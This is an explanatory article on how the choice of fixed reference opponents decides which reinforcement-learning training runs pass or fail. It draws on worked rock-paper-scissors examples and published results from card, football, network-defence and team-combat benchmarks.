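# Testing trained policies against several fixed opponents: how the choice of opponents decides which training runs fail

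## What a pass-fail test against fixed opponents measures

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the program observes to an action or to a probability for each possible action. In games, negotiations and traffic, the reward also depends on how other agents behave. Developers therefore often test a policy against a fixed opponent, which doesn't change between tests. The policy fails if it scores below a minimum they have set.

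The weakness of a pass-fail test against a fixed opponent is that the result depends on which opponent the developer chooses. A policy can do well against one opponent and badly against another that is no stronger overall. Testing against several opponents may therefore reverse some of the passes and failures from a test against only one.

### Runs, anchors and verdicts

A training run is one complete training of a policy. It starts from a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in the run, so two seeds give two independent runs of the same method. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents with the same algorithm and environment can behave very differently across seeds. Developers also save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and can test each one as a separate policy. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games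 with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) takes 27 policies for testing from a single method, nine checkpoints from each of three seeds.

Many game-playing policies learn by self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. Here, the term also covers training against a partner that learns at the same time. Self-play scores are a poor test because both sides change at once. If a policy wins half of its games against its partner, both may have improved or both may have got worse.

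An anchor, a fixed reference opponent that does not learn or change between tests, removes that ambiguity. It may still react to its opponent within a match. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested learning agents against 43 programs from old rock-paper-scissors competitions. One of these programs plays the move that beats its opponent's most frequent move so far. It is an anchor because it follows the same rule in every match, even though its moves depend on the opponent.

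A panel is the set of anchors that every policy under test plays against. A held-out opponent is an anchor that the developers kept out of both training and checkpoint selection. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a test suite built on held-out opponents. The researchers trained "background populations" of agents only for evaluation, much as image-recognition researchers hold back test images.

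The test is a table in which each row is a training run (or one checkpoint of it), each column is an anchor, and each cell holds the run's average score against that anchor. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, gives a small real example with one anchor. He trained a policy for a two-player board game with ten seeds, 12,000 games each, and scored the final checkpoints against a player that moves at random. The win rates ran from 55.7% to 93.9%. Singh set no pass mark, but eight of the ten runs would pass at 70% and only four at 80%. His table also has a column of win rates from self-play, which does not count as an anchor because the opponent was learning too.

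To turn scores into a verdict, the tester needs a threshold and what measurement laboratories call a decision rule. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British accreditation service UKAS, defines this as the agreed process for deciding from a measured value whether an item meets its specification, including how measurement uncertainty affects the decision. With one anchor, the rule can be as short as "pass if the score is at least 70%". With several anchors, it must also specify how to combine the cells of a row, for instance whether a run has to clear the threshold against every anchor or only on average.

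### An example in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a policy plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. The panel has three anchors, each of which always plays one move.

Against always-scissors, the policy wins with rock (probability 0.6) and loses with paper (0.2), so it averages 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 a round. Against always-rock, it wins with paper and loses with scissors, each with probability 0.2, so it averages 0. Against always-paper, it wins with scissors and loses with rock, so it averages 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If passing requires an average of at least 0, the policy passes against always-scissors and always-rock but fails against always-paper. The table also includes a policy that favours paper and one that favours scissors, each playing its favoured move with probability 0.6 and the other two with probability 0.2,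 and the uniform policy, which plays each move a third of the time.

| Policy (rock/paper/scissors) | Always-rock | Always-paper | Always-scissors | Average | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-heavy (60/20/20) | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Paper-heavy (20/60/20) | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Scissors-heavy (20/20/60) | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

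Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a non-transitive game, in which A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The pattern holds for the mixed policies as well as the pure moves. Paper-heavy earns 0.16 a round from rock-heavy, scissors-heavy earns 0.16 from paper-heavy, and rock-heavy earns 0.16 from scissors-heavy. None of the three is best, and all three have the same average over the panel.

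The best response to a policy is the opponent strategy that does best against it. For rock-heavy, that is always-paper. Exploitability is how much less a policy gets against its best response than optimal play would get. Optimal play here is the uniform policy, which gets 0 against any opponent, so rock-heavy has an exploitability of 0.4. Three anchors are enough to find this number because *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) includes a proof that some best response never randomises, and a single round of rock-paper-scissors has only three strategies that never randomise. Larger games have too many such strategies to check them all, so testers have to approximate the best response.

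If we remove always-paper from the panel, the most that either remaining anchor wins from rock-heavy is 0 a round. The most that any panel member wins from a policy is the policy's within-panel exploitability, which can be lower than its true exploitability but never higher. Rock-heavy now passes every test, even though it would still lose 0.4 a round to always-paper.

Exploitability is a narrow measure too. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* points out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can exploit the uniform policy, but it only breaks even on average, even against an opponent that always plays rock. When Lanctot and colleagues had it play 1,000-round matches against their 43 programs, it averaged 0 points a match, while the best of the programs, Greenberg,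 averaged +288 against the same field. A test that required +100 would therefore fail the only policy that can't be exploited. Whether that result is reasonable depends on what the policy is for.

### Harder opponents and different opponents

A new fixed opponent can change which policies pass in two ways. It may be harder or easier for every policy to beat and leave their ranking unchanged, or it may favor some policies over others and so reverse their ranking.

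Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, supply the mathematics for the distinction. They write φ(v, w) for how well policy v does against policy w. They call a game transitive if every policy has a rating f such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), and monotonic if φ(v, w) = σ(f(v) − f(w)) for some rising curve σ. The Elo system for rating chess players is of the monotonic kind: it turns a difference in rating into a probability of winning. Suppose a policy must score at least t against anchor w. In a monotonic game, with σ strictly rising, that is the same as asking for

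f(v) ≥ f(w) + σ⁻¹(t),

which is a single cut-off on the rating scale. A stronger anchor raises the cut-off and a weaker one lowers it. The order of the policies stays as it was.

Suppose two policies have Elo ratings of 1600 and 1500, and the pass mark is a 50% win rate. Against an anchor rated 1550, they win about 57% and 43% of their games, so only the better policy passes. Against an anchor rated 1900, they win about 15% and 9%, so both fail. The tester can restore the original result by lowering the pass mark to 12%. A panel of anchors also adds little in a game where Elo ratings predict win rates this way. If a policy must pass against every anchor, the result depends only on the anchor and threshold that together require the highest rating, so testing against that anchor alone would give the same result.

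The strength of the anchor still matters. In the example, the gap between the two policies shrinks from 14 percentage points to 6, and against an anchor rated 1100 it shrinks to 4. Smaller gaps are harder to tell from luck. The same effect occurs in language model testing, where developers often have one model judge other models' answers against those of a single anchor model. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 models in turn as the anchor and compared each resulting ranking with the one from a full tournament of all pairs. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the agreement was 0.957 with the middling Gemma 3 27B as the anchor and 0.818 with o3, the strongest model. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 test prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the other models were better.

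Two anchors can measure different things and so rank the same policies in different orders, which adjusting the threshold can't correct. In rock-paper-scissors, with always-scissors as the only anchor and a threshold of 0, rock-heavy passes and paper-heavy fails. The verdicts swap if always-paper is the only anchor, and any threshold low enough to pass rock-heavy would then pass paper-heavy too.

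The order of policies can depend on the anchor even when there is no rock-paper-scissors cycle. Suppose one policy beats anchor A in 70% of games and anchor B in 55%, while a second policy beats A in 55% and B in 70%. Both policies beat both anchors, but with a pass mark of 60%, the first fails against B and the second fails against A. Something close to this happens with language models. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and found no three that beat one another in a circle. The ranking still depended on which model served as the fixed baseline, because the margins of victory did not fit a single scale. A tester who finds no cycles therefore has not shown that the choice of anchor is harmless.

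Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others. They remark that few games are purely one or the other. They also warn that a policy that appears simply worse than another may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has tested, which is a risk with every panel. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper, and never scissors, would conclude that paper is better.

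### False passes and false fails

ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* defines a false-pass result as one that misses an existing defect, and a false-fail result as one that reports a defect that does not exist. The definitions also apply to policies, except that a policy's result depends on its opponent too. A software crash depends on the software and its inputs, whereas rock-heavy's −0.4 depends on both rock-heavy and always-paper. A policy therefore gets a false pass if it passes but will fall short of the required standard against the opponents it will really meet, and a false fail if it fails but will reach that standard against them.

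Whether the rock-heavy policy should pass depends on the opponents it will face. Against any mix of opponents who do not adapt to it, its average score per round is 0.4 times the difference between their share of scissors and their share of paper. Suppose the standard is again "at least 0". If the opponents play 50% scissors, 30% paper and 20% rock, the policy earns +0.08 a round and should pass, so a panel that requires it to clear all three anchors gives a false fail. If the shares of scissors and paper are swapped, the policy earns −0.08. The panel's fail is then correct, and a test against always-scissors alone would give a false pass.

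The policy and the panel were the same in both cases. A verdict can be right or wrong about anything beyond the panel only once someone specifies which opponents the policy will meet and roughly how often it will meet each. A larger panel is therefore not automatically more accurate, because a new anchor may expose a real weakness or may make a policy fail the test over an opponent it will never face.

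That description should also include adaptive opponents. The competition program that counts its opponent's moves would soon play mostly paper against rock-heavy and win close to 0.4 a round. Where such opponents are common, exploitability is a better guide than any average over players who never adjust.

The uniform policy is an exception because it meets the standard of 0 against every opponent. But that guarantee applies to optimal play in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and much of what developers want to test does not fit that description. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles or make up most of the traffic. The proportion may also change from day to day. A policy that passes among human drivers may do badly on a road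 full of copies of itself.

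## How a single opponent misjudges training runs

A policy trained by self-play always has one opponent available, its training partner. Testing against that partner requires nothing extra, but the result can be badly wrong. Testing against one fixed opponent instead removes some of the errors but not all of them.

### A collapse that the training partner missed

The ten runs of *Territory Paint Wars* that won between 55.7% and 93.9% of their games against a random player used the third version of Singh's training method. The first two versions had failed, the second in a way that did not show in games against the training partner.

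In the game, two players move around a 10 × 10 grid at the same time, and each paints the tile it stands on. A player can also lock its tile so that the opponent can't take it. After 250 steps, the player with more tiles wins. Both players learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that moves a policy in small updates towards actions that earned more reward than expected.

The first version trained for 84,000 games and then won 26.8% of its games against a player that moves at random. Another random player would have won half. Singh traced the failure to five errors, one of which made the reward for locking tiles so large that it outweighed all the other rewards. With the errors corrected, the second version won 73.5% of its games against the random player after 8,000 training games. Singh continued training, and after 12,000 games the win rate had fallen to 21.6%.

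This decline did not show in the policy's games against its partner, where its win rate over the last 100 training games stayed near 50% throughout. According to Singh, each player kept adapting to the other's current habits, so both became specialists in beating one opponent and stayed evenly matched. With a pass mark of 60% against the random player, the policy would have passed at 8,000 games and failed at 12,000. With a pass mark based on its games against its partner, it would have had much the same result both times.

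A high score against the partner can also mislead. Singh trained a variant of the third version without the step that scales all inputs to between 0 and 1. After 8,400 training games, it was winning 97–100% of its recent games against its partner, but at the end of training it won only 12.6% of its games against the random player.

### Which of the ten runs fail

The third version is the same as the second, except that a random player replaces the partner in 20% of training games. Its ten runs averaged 77.1% against the random player after 12,000 games. None fails at a pass mark of 50%, but two fail at 60%, three at 75% and six at 80%.

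If we set a pass mark of 56% for these win rates and the runs' self-play win rates, four runs fail against the partner, one fails against the random player, and none fails against both.

| Seed | Against partner | Against random player | Fails at 56% against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 55.4% | 56.8% | Partner |
| 44 | 49.9% | 84.8% | Partner |
| 46 | 56.1% | 55.7% | Random player |
| 47 | 55.5% | 75.8% | Partner |
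| 48 | 55.6% | 80.6% | Partner |

Most of these pass-or-fail results are too close to trust. Against the partner, seeds 43, 47 and 48 fall short of the threshold by about half a point, and seed 46 passes it by a tenth of a point. Against the random player, seeds 43 and 46 are about one point apart. Singh puts the margin of error for these runs, at 100 games each, at roughly 10 points.

The two columns also measure different things. The random player met only the finished policy, whereas the partner's figure is cumulative and includes games from the start of training, when neither player knew anything. Each run also had its own partner, and the partners may have differed in strength. Singh's table doesn't separate out the 20% of games in which the random player stood in for the partner. If the partner's figure includes them, a policy that won half its games against its partner and 77% against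 the random player would show about 55%, which is close to the figure for several of the runs.

Seed 46 scores about 6 points higher than seed 44 against the partner but 29 points lower against the random player, a disagreement too large to put down to luck. Across all ten runs, Singh reports a correlation of 0.47 between the two scores. This suggests that the score against the partner partly predicts the score against the random player, but a correlation of that size among ten runs could also be chance.

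The random player is a weaker test of the third version than of the second, because the third version's policies, unlike the second's, trained against it. The rise from 21.6% to 77.1% may therefore reflect practice against this opponent as well as better play in general. Singh did not test the ten policies against a third opponent, which could have separated the two effects. But practice alone does not guarantee a pass, since the variant that won only 12.6% had also met the random player in a fifth of its training games.

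### Three opponents that mostly agree

A low pass rate may also just mean that the opponent is strong. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) scored ten training configurations against three fixed opponents. Big 2 is a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all 13 cards, so the chance level is 25%. The policy under test takes one seat, and three copies of the same opponent take the others. Random picks a legal play at random, and Greedy plays the weakest legal combination it holds. Smart follows rules of thumb, such as keeping pairs together and not wasting 2s, the highest cards.

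Five of the configurations use PPO, and some of those runs include an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. The other five use Monte Carlo Q, SARSA and Q-learning, which learn to predict the final score each possible play will lead to and then choose the play with the highest prediction. Each win rate below comes from 1,000 games with one training seed.

| Configuration | Random | Greedy | Smart |
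|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, self-play, bonus 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, past checkpoints as opponents, bonus 0.05 | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, self-play, bonus 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| PPO, self-play, no bonus | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO, trained only against Smart, bonus 0.05 | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| SARSA, self-play | 81.0% | 44.2% | 30.6% |
| Monte Carlo Q, self-play | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
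| Q-learning, self-play | 79.2% | 49.8% | 27.3% |
| Monte Carlo Q, trained only against Smart | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |
| Monte Carlo Q, past checkpoints as opponents | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |

At a pass mark of 50%, no configuration fails against Random, four fail against Greedy and all ten fail against Smart. A developer who tested only against Random would conclude that every run had worked, and one who tested only against Smart would conclude that none had.

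However, the order of the runs hardly changes between opponents. All five PPO runs finish above the other five against every opponent, and the top three are the same in each column. If the pass mark is 82% against Random, 52% against Greedy and 35% against Smart, the five PPO runs pass against all three opponents and the other five fail against all three. The opponents here differ mainly in difficulty, which separate thresholds can correct for.

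A 50% mark is also a strange choice for a game that an average player wins a quarter of the time. Patwa counts a policy as successful against an opponent if it wins more than 25% of its games and has a positive average score. (The winner scores a point for each card left in the other hands, and each loser loses a point for each card left in their own.) Only one of the thirty results fails this test. Q-learning won 27.3% of its games against Smart but lost an average of 0.80 points a game.

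The order does change lower down. Q-learning beats SARSA by 5.6 points against Greedy and trails it by 3.3 points against Smart. With a pass mark of 47% against Greedy, Q-learning would pass and SARSA would fail, while a pass mark of 29% against Smart would reverse the results. The gap against Smart is small enough to be luck, and with one seed per configuration, even a real gap would only show that these two runs differ, not that the methods do.

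### A football agent that beat only one opponent

A much larger reversal appears in a football simulator. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), in *Google Research Football*, trained an agent, A, against the simulator's built-in bot, which follows hand-written rules. They then froze A and trained a second agent, B, against it. A beat the bot by an average of 4.25 goals a game. B beat A by an average of 11.93 but lost to the bot by an average of 0.27.

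If each player's strength were a single number and the goal difference were the gap between two players' numbers, B would have beaten the bot by about 16 goals. If passing requires better than a draw, B passes easily against A but fails against the bot. No threshold for results against the bot would pass B and fail A, even though B always beats A heavily.

Kurach and colleagues describe this as a lack of transitivity. It may not be a full rock-paper-scissors cycle, because B and the bot could be evenly matched. B's result against the bot had a standard deviation of 0.33 goals over five repetitions of the experiment. Either way, A did more than four goals better than B against the same bot, so B's twelve-goal margin over A didn't predict how B would do against the bot.

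A was also a poor test of B, since B had trained only against A. The experiment was meant to show what happens when a policy learns to exploit one fixed opponent's weaknesses. A developer who watched only B's training score would have seen it improve and had no reason to stop training.

Changing only the opponent's difficulty can change how training methods rank. The football bot has a setting for how fast it reacts and makes decisions, and Kurach and colleagues trained several methods at each of three levels. With the same reward scheme, PPO beat the easy bot by 8.71 goals after 50 million steps, and DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, beat it by 7.06 after 500 million. Against the medium bot, PPO won by 1.11 and DQN by 2.18. Against the hard bot, PPO lost by 0.75 and DQN won by 1.20. Each level had its own training runs, so these figures compare methods, not individual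 policies. Still, at those training lengths, a developer who chose between the two methods by their results against the easy bot would have picked the weaker one for the hard bot.

Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, cite the case of A and B as evidence that a single fixed opponent misleads. Their own results, from a team combat game, include a case in which the choice of opponent made no difference. Their strongest trained baseline lost to all three of their scripted opponents after 40 million steps of training. After 250 million, it won 579 of 600 games against them. If the games were split evenly, it won at least 89% against each opponent, even if all 21 games it didn't win were against the same one. With a 50% pass mark, the early checkpoint would have failed and the late one would have passed against any of the three. Additional opponents matter most for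 policies nearer the threshold and for policies that have specialised.

### Network defenders and their attackers

The CAGE challenges are public competitions in which a program defends a simulated computer network against a scripted attacker. The defender loses points while the attacker holds machines and each time the defender restores a machine to a clean state, so the best possible score is 0.

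The second challenge used two active attackers. BLine knows the network in advance and follows a fixed path through it. Meander has to explore, and tries to take over each part of the network before moving to the next. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, ran six of their defenders for 1,000 games against each attacker. These are the average scores in games of 100 steps:

| Defender | BLine | Meander |
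|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −11.50 | −19.45 |
| Ensemble | −12.08 | −19.81 |
| Tuned PPO | −17.04 | −22.82 |
| Transfer Learning + Embedding | −17.72 | −24.31 |
| Hierarchical PPO | −17.72 | −57.89 |
| Transfer Learning | −19.82 | −18.24 |

Transfer Learning, which trained on one attacker at a time in sequence, is the worst of the six against BLine and the best against Meander. With a pass mark of −19, it is the only one that fails against BLine and the only one that passes against Meander, so all six verdicts reverse when the attacker changes.

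That threshold is hand-picked, and some of the margins behind it are small. Wolk and colleagues report high variance between seeds, and only 1.2 points separate Transfer Learning from Multi-Ensemble against Meander. The evidence is stronger for Hierarchical PPO, which splits each decision into what to do and which machine to do it to. It is level with or close to two other defenders against BLine and ahead of Transfer Learning, but against Meander it loses more than twice as many points as any other defender. A developer who tested only against BLine would have missed this. Adjusting the thresholds can't help, because any threshold against BLine that passes Transfer Learning also passes Hierarchical PPO.

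A policy's training opponents only partly explain how well it does against each test opponent. Wolk and colleagues think Transfer Learning did well against Meander because it had trained more against Meander than against BLine. But Hierarchical PPO had also trained against both attackers, in rotation. Training only against the test opponent doesn't always give the best result against it, either. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that a defender trained only against Meander did slightly worse against Meander than one trained against both attackers. In Big 2, the PPO run that trained only against Smart won 37.8% of its games against Smart, while the self-play run with the same entropy bonus won 43.5%.

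How hard an attacker is for a particular defender depends on more than the attacker's strength. Wolk and colleagues also tested their defenders against an attack strategy that none of the defenders had met in training. The defenders' overall performance dropped, even though the new strategy was less efficient than the ones they had trained against.

The challenge also includes an attacker called Sleep, which does nothing. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes a winning CAGE entry, reports a perfect score of 0 against Sleep at every game length, compared with −8.09 against BLine and −4.58 against Meander over 100 steps. A test against Sleep alone would pass any defender that avoids penalised actions, including one that never acts. In the second challenge, the defender that never acts ranked last among the organisers' baselines, with an average of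 −1,134 against BLine over 100 steps.

In the fourth challenge, changing the attacker looks more like changing the difficulty. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) tested the two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against the standard attacker and a harsher one that takes control of machines faster and spends more of its time on actions that lower the defender's score. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. Both lost about six times as many points, and H-MARL stayed ahead. H-MARL would pass and KEEP would fail with a pass mark of −150 against the standard attacker or −1,000 against the harsher one.

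The audit by Rice and colleagues also shows how much scores can vary between training runs against the same attacker. After repairing faults in KEEP's training code, they retrained it from three seeds. The average scores ranged from −317 to −190, a spread more than twice the gap between the two reference defenders. At a pass mark of −200, one run passes and two fail.

### Why researchers still use one anchor

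The main attraction of a single anchor is that it requires fewer test games. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) compared their training method, KLENT, with five others on five board games, using three seeds for each method and game. They tested the policies from these 90 runs at many points during training, with 1,024 games each time. A second anchor for each board game would have doubled the number of test games.

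The fixed opponents in the KLENT experiments are trained checkpoints from Pgx, a public library of game simulators, with one checkpoint for each game. Anyone can download the same opponents and repeat the test. Fixed opponents also let researchers compare how fast methods learn, which self-play scores cannot show. KLENT needed 75 million simulator steps to reach an average win rate of 50% against the Pgx checkpoints, while the best competing method, a variant of the game-playing system AlphaZero, needed 300 million.

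A larger pool of opponents can make scores harder to compare across papers. Ota and colleagues found that the Elo rating of an unchanged policy could shift considerably when they changed the other policies in the pool, so they reported Elo scores only as a supplement. A win rate against one named checkpoint doesn't depend on which other policies were tested.

Ota and colleagues give reasons for their choice of anchor. The Pgx work was peer reviewed, covers several games and includes a Go policy that beat Pachi, an established Go program, by 62 games to 38. Ota and colleagues also tested KLENT directly on a 9 × 9 Go board, where it won 81% of its games against Pachi and 100% against GNU Go, an older program. These results make it less likely that KLENT had merely found a weakness in the Pgx checkpoint, but they cover only Go, so that remains possible for the other four games.

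Win rates against the anchor are also comparable across papers only if everyone runs the anchor the same way. In 9 × 9 Go, the AlphaZero policy won 34% of its games when neither side looked ahead before moving, but 7% when both sides searched with 800 simulations before each move. KLENT won 89% under both conditions. If a paper reported AlphaZero's win rate "against the Pgx baseline" without the search setting, the figure could be either 34% or 7%.

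Rice and colleagues found this kind of omission in all five published tables they examined from the CAGE 4 literature. The tables compare defenders, but none gives all four of these details: which released version of the defender the researchers ran, how it sampled its actions, what criterion they scored it by and which attacker it faced.

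## Choosing the opponents for the panel

A tester who adds opponents without a plan may end up with several that test the same thing. It is safer to start by listing the opponents the policy will meet in use, with a rough estimate of how often it will meet each, and then look for candidate anchors that resemble them. The tester next checks each candidate's strength and style and drops near-duplicates. Finally, the tester keeps some anchors out of training and checkpoint selection, and freezes the version and settings of every anchor.

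For a card game on a public server, the first list might include casual players, experts and other programs. For a network defender, it might include attackers who know the network and attackers who have to explore it. Without such a list, people tend to fill the panel with the opponents that are easiest to download.

### Kinds of anchor

| Anchor | Weakness it can reveal | What it leaves hidden | Main cost |
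|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | The policy has collapsed or never learned | Differences between competent policies | Almost none |
| Scripted bot | The policy can't handle one known plan | Weaknesses that the script never attacks | A programmer's time |
| Past checkpoint | The policy has forgotten how to beat older habits | Faults present throughout the training run | Storage |
| Independent run of the same method | The policy has specialised in its own training partner | Faults that the method always produces | Another full training run |
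| Agent from another method | The policy relies on habits peculiar to its method | Faults common to all the trained agents | Building and tuning a second method |
| Search-based agent | The policy makes errors that looking ahead can punish | Trouble with unusual or human play | Computing time on every move |
| Human-like model | The policy can't handle the habits of real players | Trouble with people who adapt | A large store of recorded games |

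Building an anchor takes time once, while playing against it takes time in every game. Hawili and colleagues played 7,200 games of MARL-BattleGrounds among six trained and three scripted teams in 8.2 minutes on one graphics card, but training one of the PPO teams took about four hours. When a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, controlled a team, 90 games took three and a half hours. A game with a human player takes about an hour.

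Human opponents are expensive, but they can expose faults that no program on the panel exploits. The strongest trained team in MARL-BattleGrounds never lost by more than 14 points in 960 games against other programs on three of the maps. The game's lead developer then beat it three times on those maps, by 12, 17 and 20 points. In the replays, one of the team's players used its damage boost 16 times, never with an enemy in reach. This basic fault had survived play against all the other opponents. Three games against the game's designer, who had unlimited thinking time, don't show how ordinary players would do.

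A human-like model can partly substitute for human opponents. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for competitive Pokémon battles, some of them on recorded human games. Their best agent won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won games against an expert, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row, whereas a frozen model of human play will not adapt to its opponent.

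A tester can also train an exploiter against each policy, but that means a new training run for every row of the score table.

### Checking strength

An anchor can't separate the runs if they all beat it or all lose to it. The first case occurs in the Pokémon experiments, where Angliss and colleagues tested seven trained agents against three scripted opponents. One opponent picks moves at random, one picks the move with the highest power, and one weighs several rules of thumb, such as how the two sides' Pokémon types match up. Four of the agents first learned to imitate human players, and three of those went on to reinforcement learning. "Double oracle" means training against a mixture of earlier agents, weighted by how they do against one another. The figures are wins in 100 games, with all agents using the same team.

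| Agent | Random | Highest power | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then past checkpoints as opponents | 99 | 94 | 78 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 100 | 78 | 75 |
| Past checkpoints as opponents | 98 | 52 | 60 |
| Self-play | 99 | 71 | 48 |
| Imitation, then double oracle | 96 | 73 | 38 |
| Imitation only | 95 | 47 | 35 |
| Double oracle | 96 | 67 | 0 |

All seven agents won at least 95 games against the random player, and luck could explain most of the differences between their results. If a policy has to pass against every anchor, including the random player changes no verdict at any pass mark up to 95%. If the verdict depends on an average, including it adds nearly the same amount to every score. The random player may still be worth keeping to detect collapse, since games against it revealed the one in *Territory Paint Wars*, but its results show almost nothing about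 which of these seven agents is best.

Against the rules-of-thumb bot, the same agents won between 0 and 78 games. These results also show why a tester should check an opponent's style as well as its strength. The double-oracle agent lost all 100 games to this bot, yet it won 67 against the highest-power bot and beat the agent trained on past checkpoints by 62 games to 38. The agent trained on past checkpoints beat the rules-of-thumb bot by 60 games to 40. A score of 0 from an otherwise competent agent may mean that the bot exploits a specific weakness or that the test is faulty, so the games are worth watching.

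An anchor that is too strong causes the opposite problem, because every run loses to it, though a finer score can sometimes still separate the runs. In the first MARL-BattleGrounds study of training settings, none of 54 runs beat any of the three scripted bots after 40 million game steps. A pass mark based on winning would have failed all of them. But Hawili and colleagues scored each run by its point margin, its own points minus its opponent's. At that stage the six methods were losing to the bots by 1.7 to 12.5 points a game, so the margins could still separate them.

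To check a candidate opponent, the tester runs it against existing policies of differing quality and looks at how widely their scores vary. If the scores vary no more than luck would produce, the tester can't use that opponent to rank those policies. The result depends on the policies as well as the opponent, since the same three scripted bots did separate the later checkpoints from the earlier ones.

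### The MARL-BattleGrounds validation panel

In MARL-BattleGrounds, two teams of five fight until one has 20 points and is ahead. Hawili and colleagues built a panel of four fixed opponents, or anchors, to monitor training and choose checkpoints. Three are the scripted bots TDM-Alpha, TDM-Beta and TDM-Gamma. The fourth is a team trained for 250 million game steps with recurrent MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, here with a memory for each player.

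All six policies under test trained against the same mixture of opponents. The opponent was the policy's current self in 60% of games, one of its own recent checkpoints in 20%, one of six recurrent MAPPO models in 15%, and TDM-Alpha or TDM-Beta in the remaining 5%. The six MAPPO models had much less training than the MAPPO team on the panel. No policy trained against that team or against TDM-Gamma.

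The benchmark sets aside five maps for validation, but the panel uses only four. Hawili and colleagues left out map 45 because the scripted bots' route-finding fails there, so a win would measure that failure rather than how well the policy played.

Four anchors on four maps make 16 combinations. A routine check consists of eight games per combination, and the score is the average point margin across all 16, weighted equally. At the end of a run, its two best checkpoints and its last one each play 256 new games, and the one with the highest margin represents the run. The games are new because the checkpoint that scores best out of many has usually been partly lucky. Hawili and colleagues also report kills and deaths, since a team that avoids fighting can get a deceptively good margin.

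The selected checkpoints of the six methods had margins between +1.9 and +7.3 points a game against the panel, so all six pass if the pass mark is 0. They also finished above the three scripted bots in a later tournament on five new maps.

These margins are averages over four anchors, so they can hide differences between the results against each one. Another experiment by Hawili and colleagues reports separate scores against each opponent. They took their strongest team and replaced one of its five players with a player trained by another method. The original team was trained with recurrent IPPO, in which each player learns from its own view of the game. The table shows how much the replacement changed the team's point margin, averaged over the five positions. The recurrent MAPPO opponent is a different model from the one on the panel but was trained with the same method. "Feedforward" players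 have no memory, and QMIX and PQN-VDN are team forms of Q-learning.

| Replacement from | TDM-Alpha | TDM-Beta | TDM-Gamma | Recurrent MAPPO | Feedforward IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent MAPPO | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| QMIX | −1.3 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −1.6 | −3.4 |
| Feedforward IPPO | −3.7 | −4.4 | −4.5 | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| Feedforward MAPPO | −3.0 | −3.7 | −3.6 | −4.6 | −6.3 |
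| PQN-VDN | −5.3 | −5.7 | −6.1 | −3.4 | −3.8 |

Suppose a replacement passes if it lowers the team's performance by no more than 4 points. The feedforward MAPPO players then pass against all three scripted bots and fail against both trained teams, while the PQN-VDN players do the reverse. The threshold is hand-picked, but the order of the two replacements also changes against other trained teams. The feedforward MAPPO players lower performance more than the PQN-VDN players against five of the six trained teams in the experiment.

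### Finding near-duplicates

The three scripted bots produce nearly the same pattern of scores in that table. A tester can measure this by calculating the correlation between two columns, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly in step and near 0 if they are unrelated. Over the five rows, the correlation is at least 0.98 between any two scripted bots, 0.58 to 0.70 between a scripted bot and the recurrent MAPPO team, and 0.26 to 0.40 between a scripted bot and the feedforward IPPO team.

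Two anchors whose columns correlate almost perfectly give the same ranking, so the second adds games but little information. It also makes whatever they both measure count for more in the panel's score. With equal weights, the three scripted bots supply three-quarters of the MARL-BattleGrounds panel's score, although on this evidence they act almost like one opponent.

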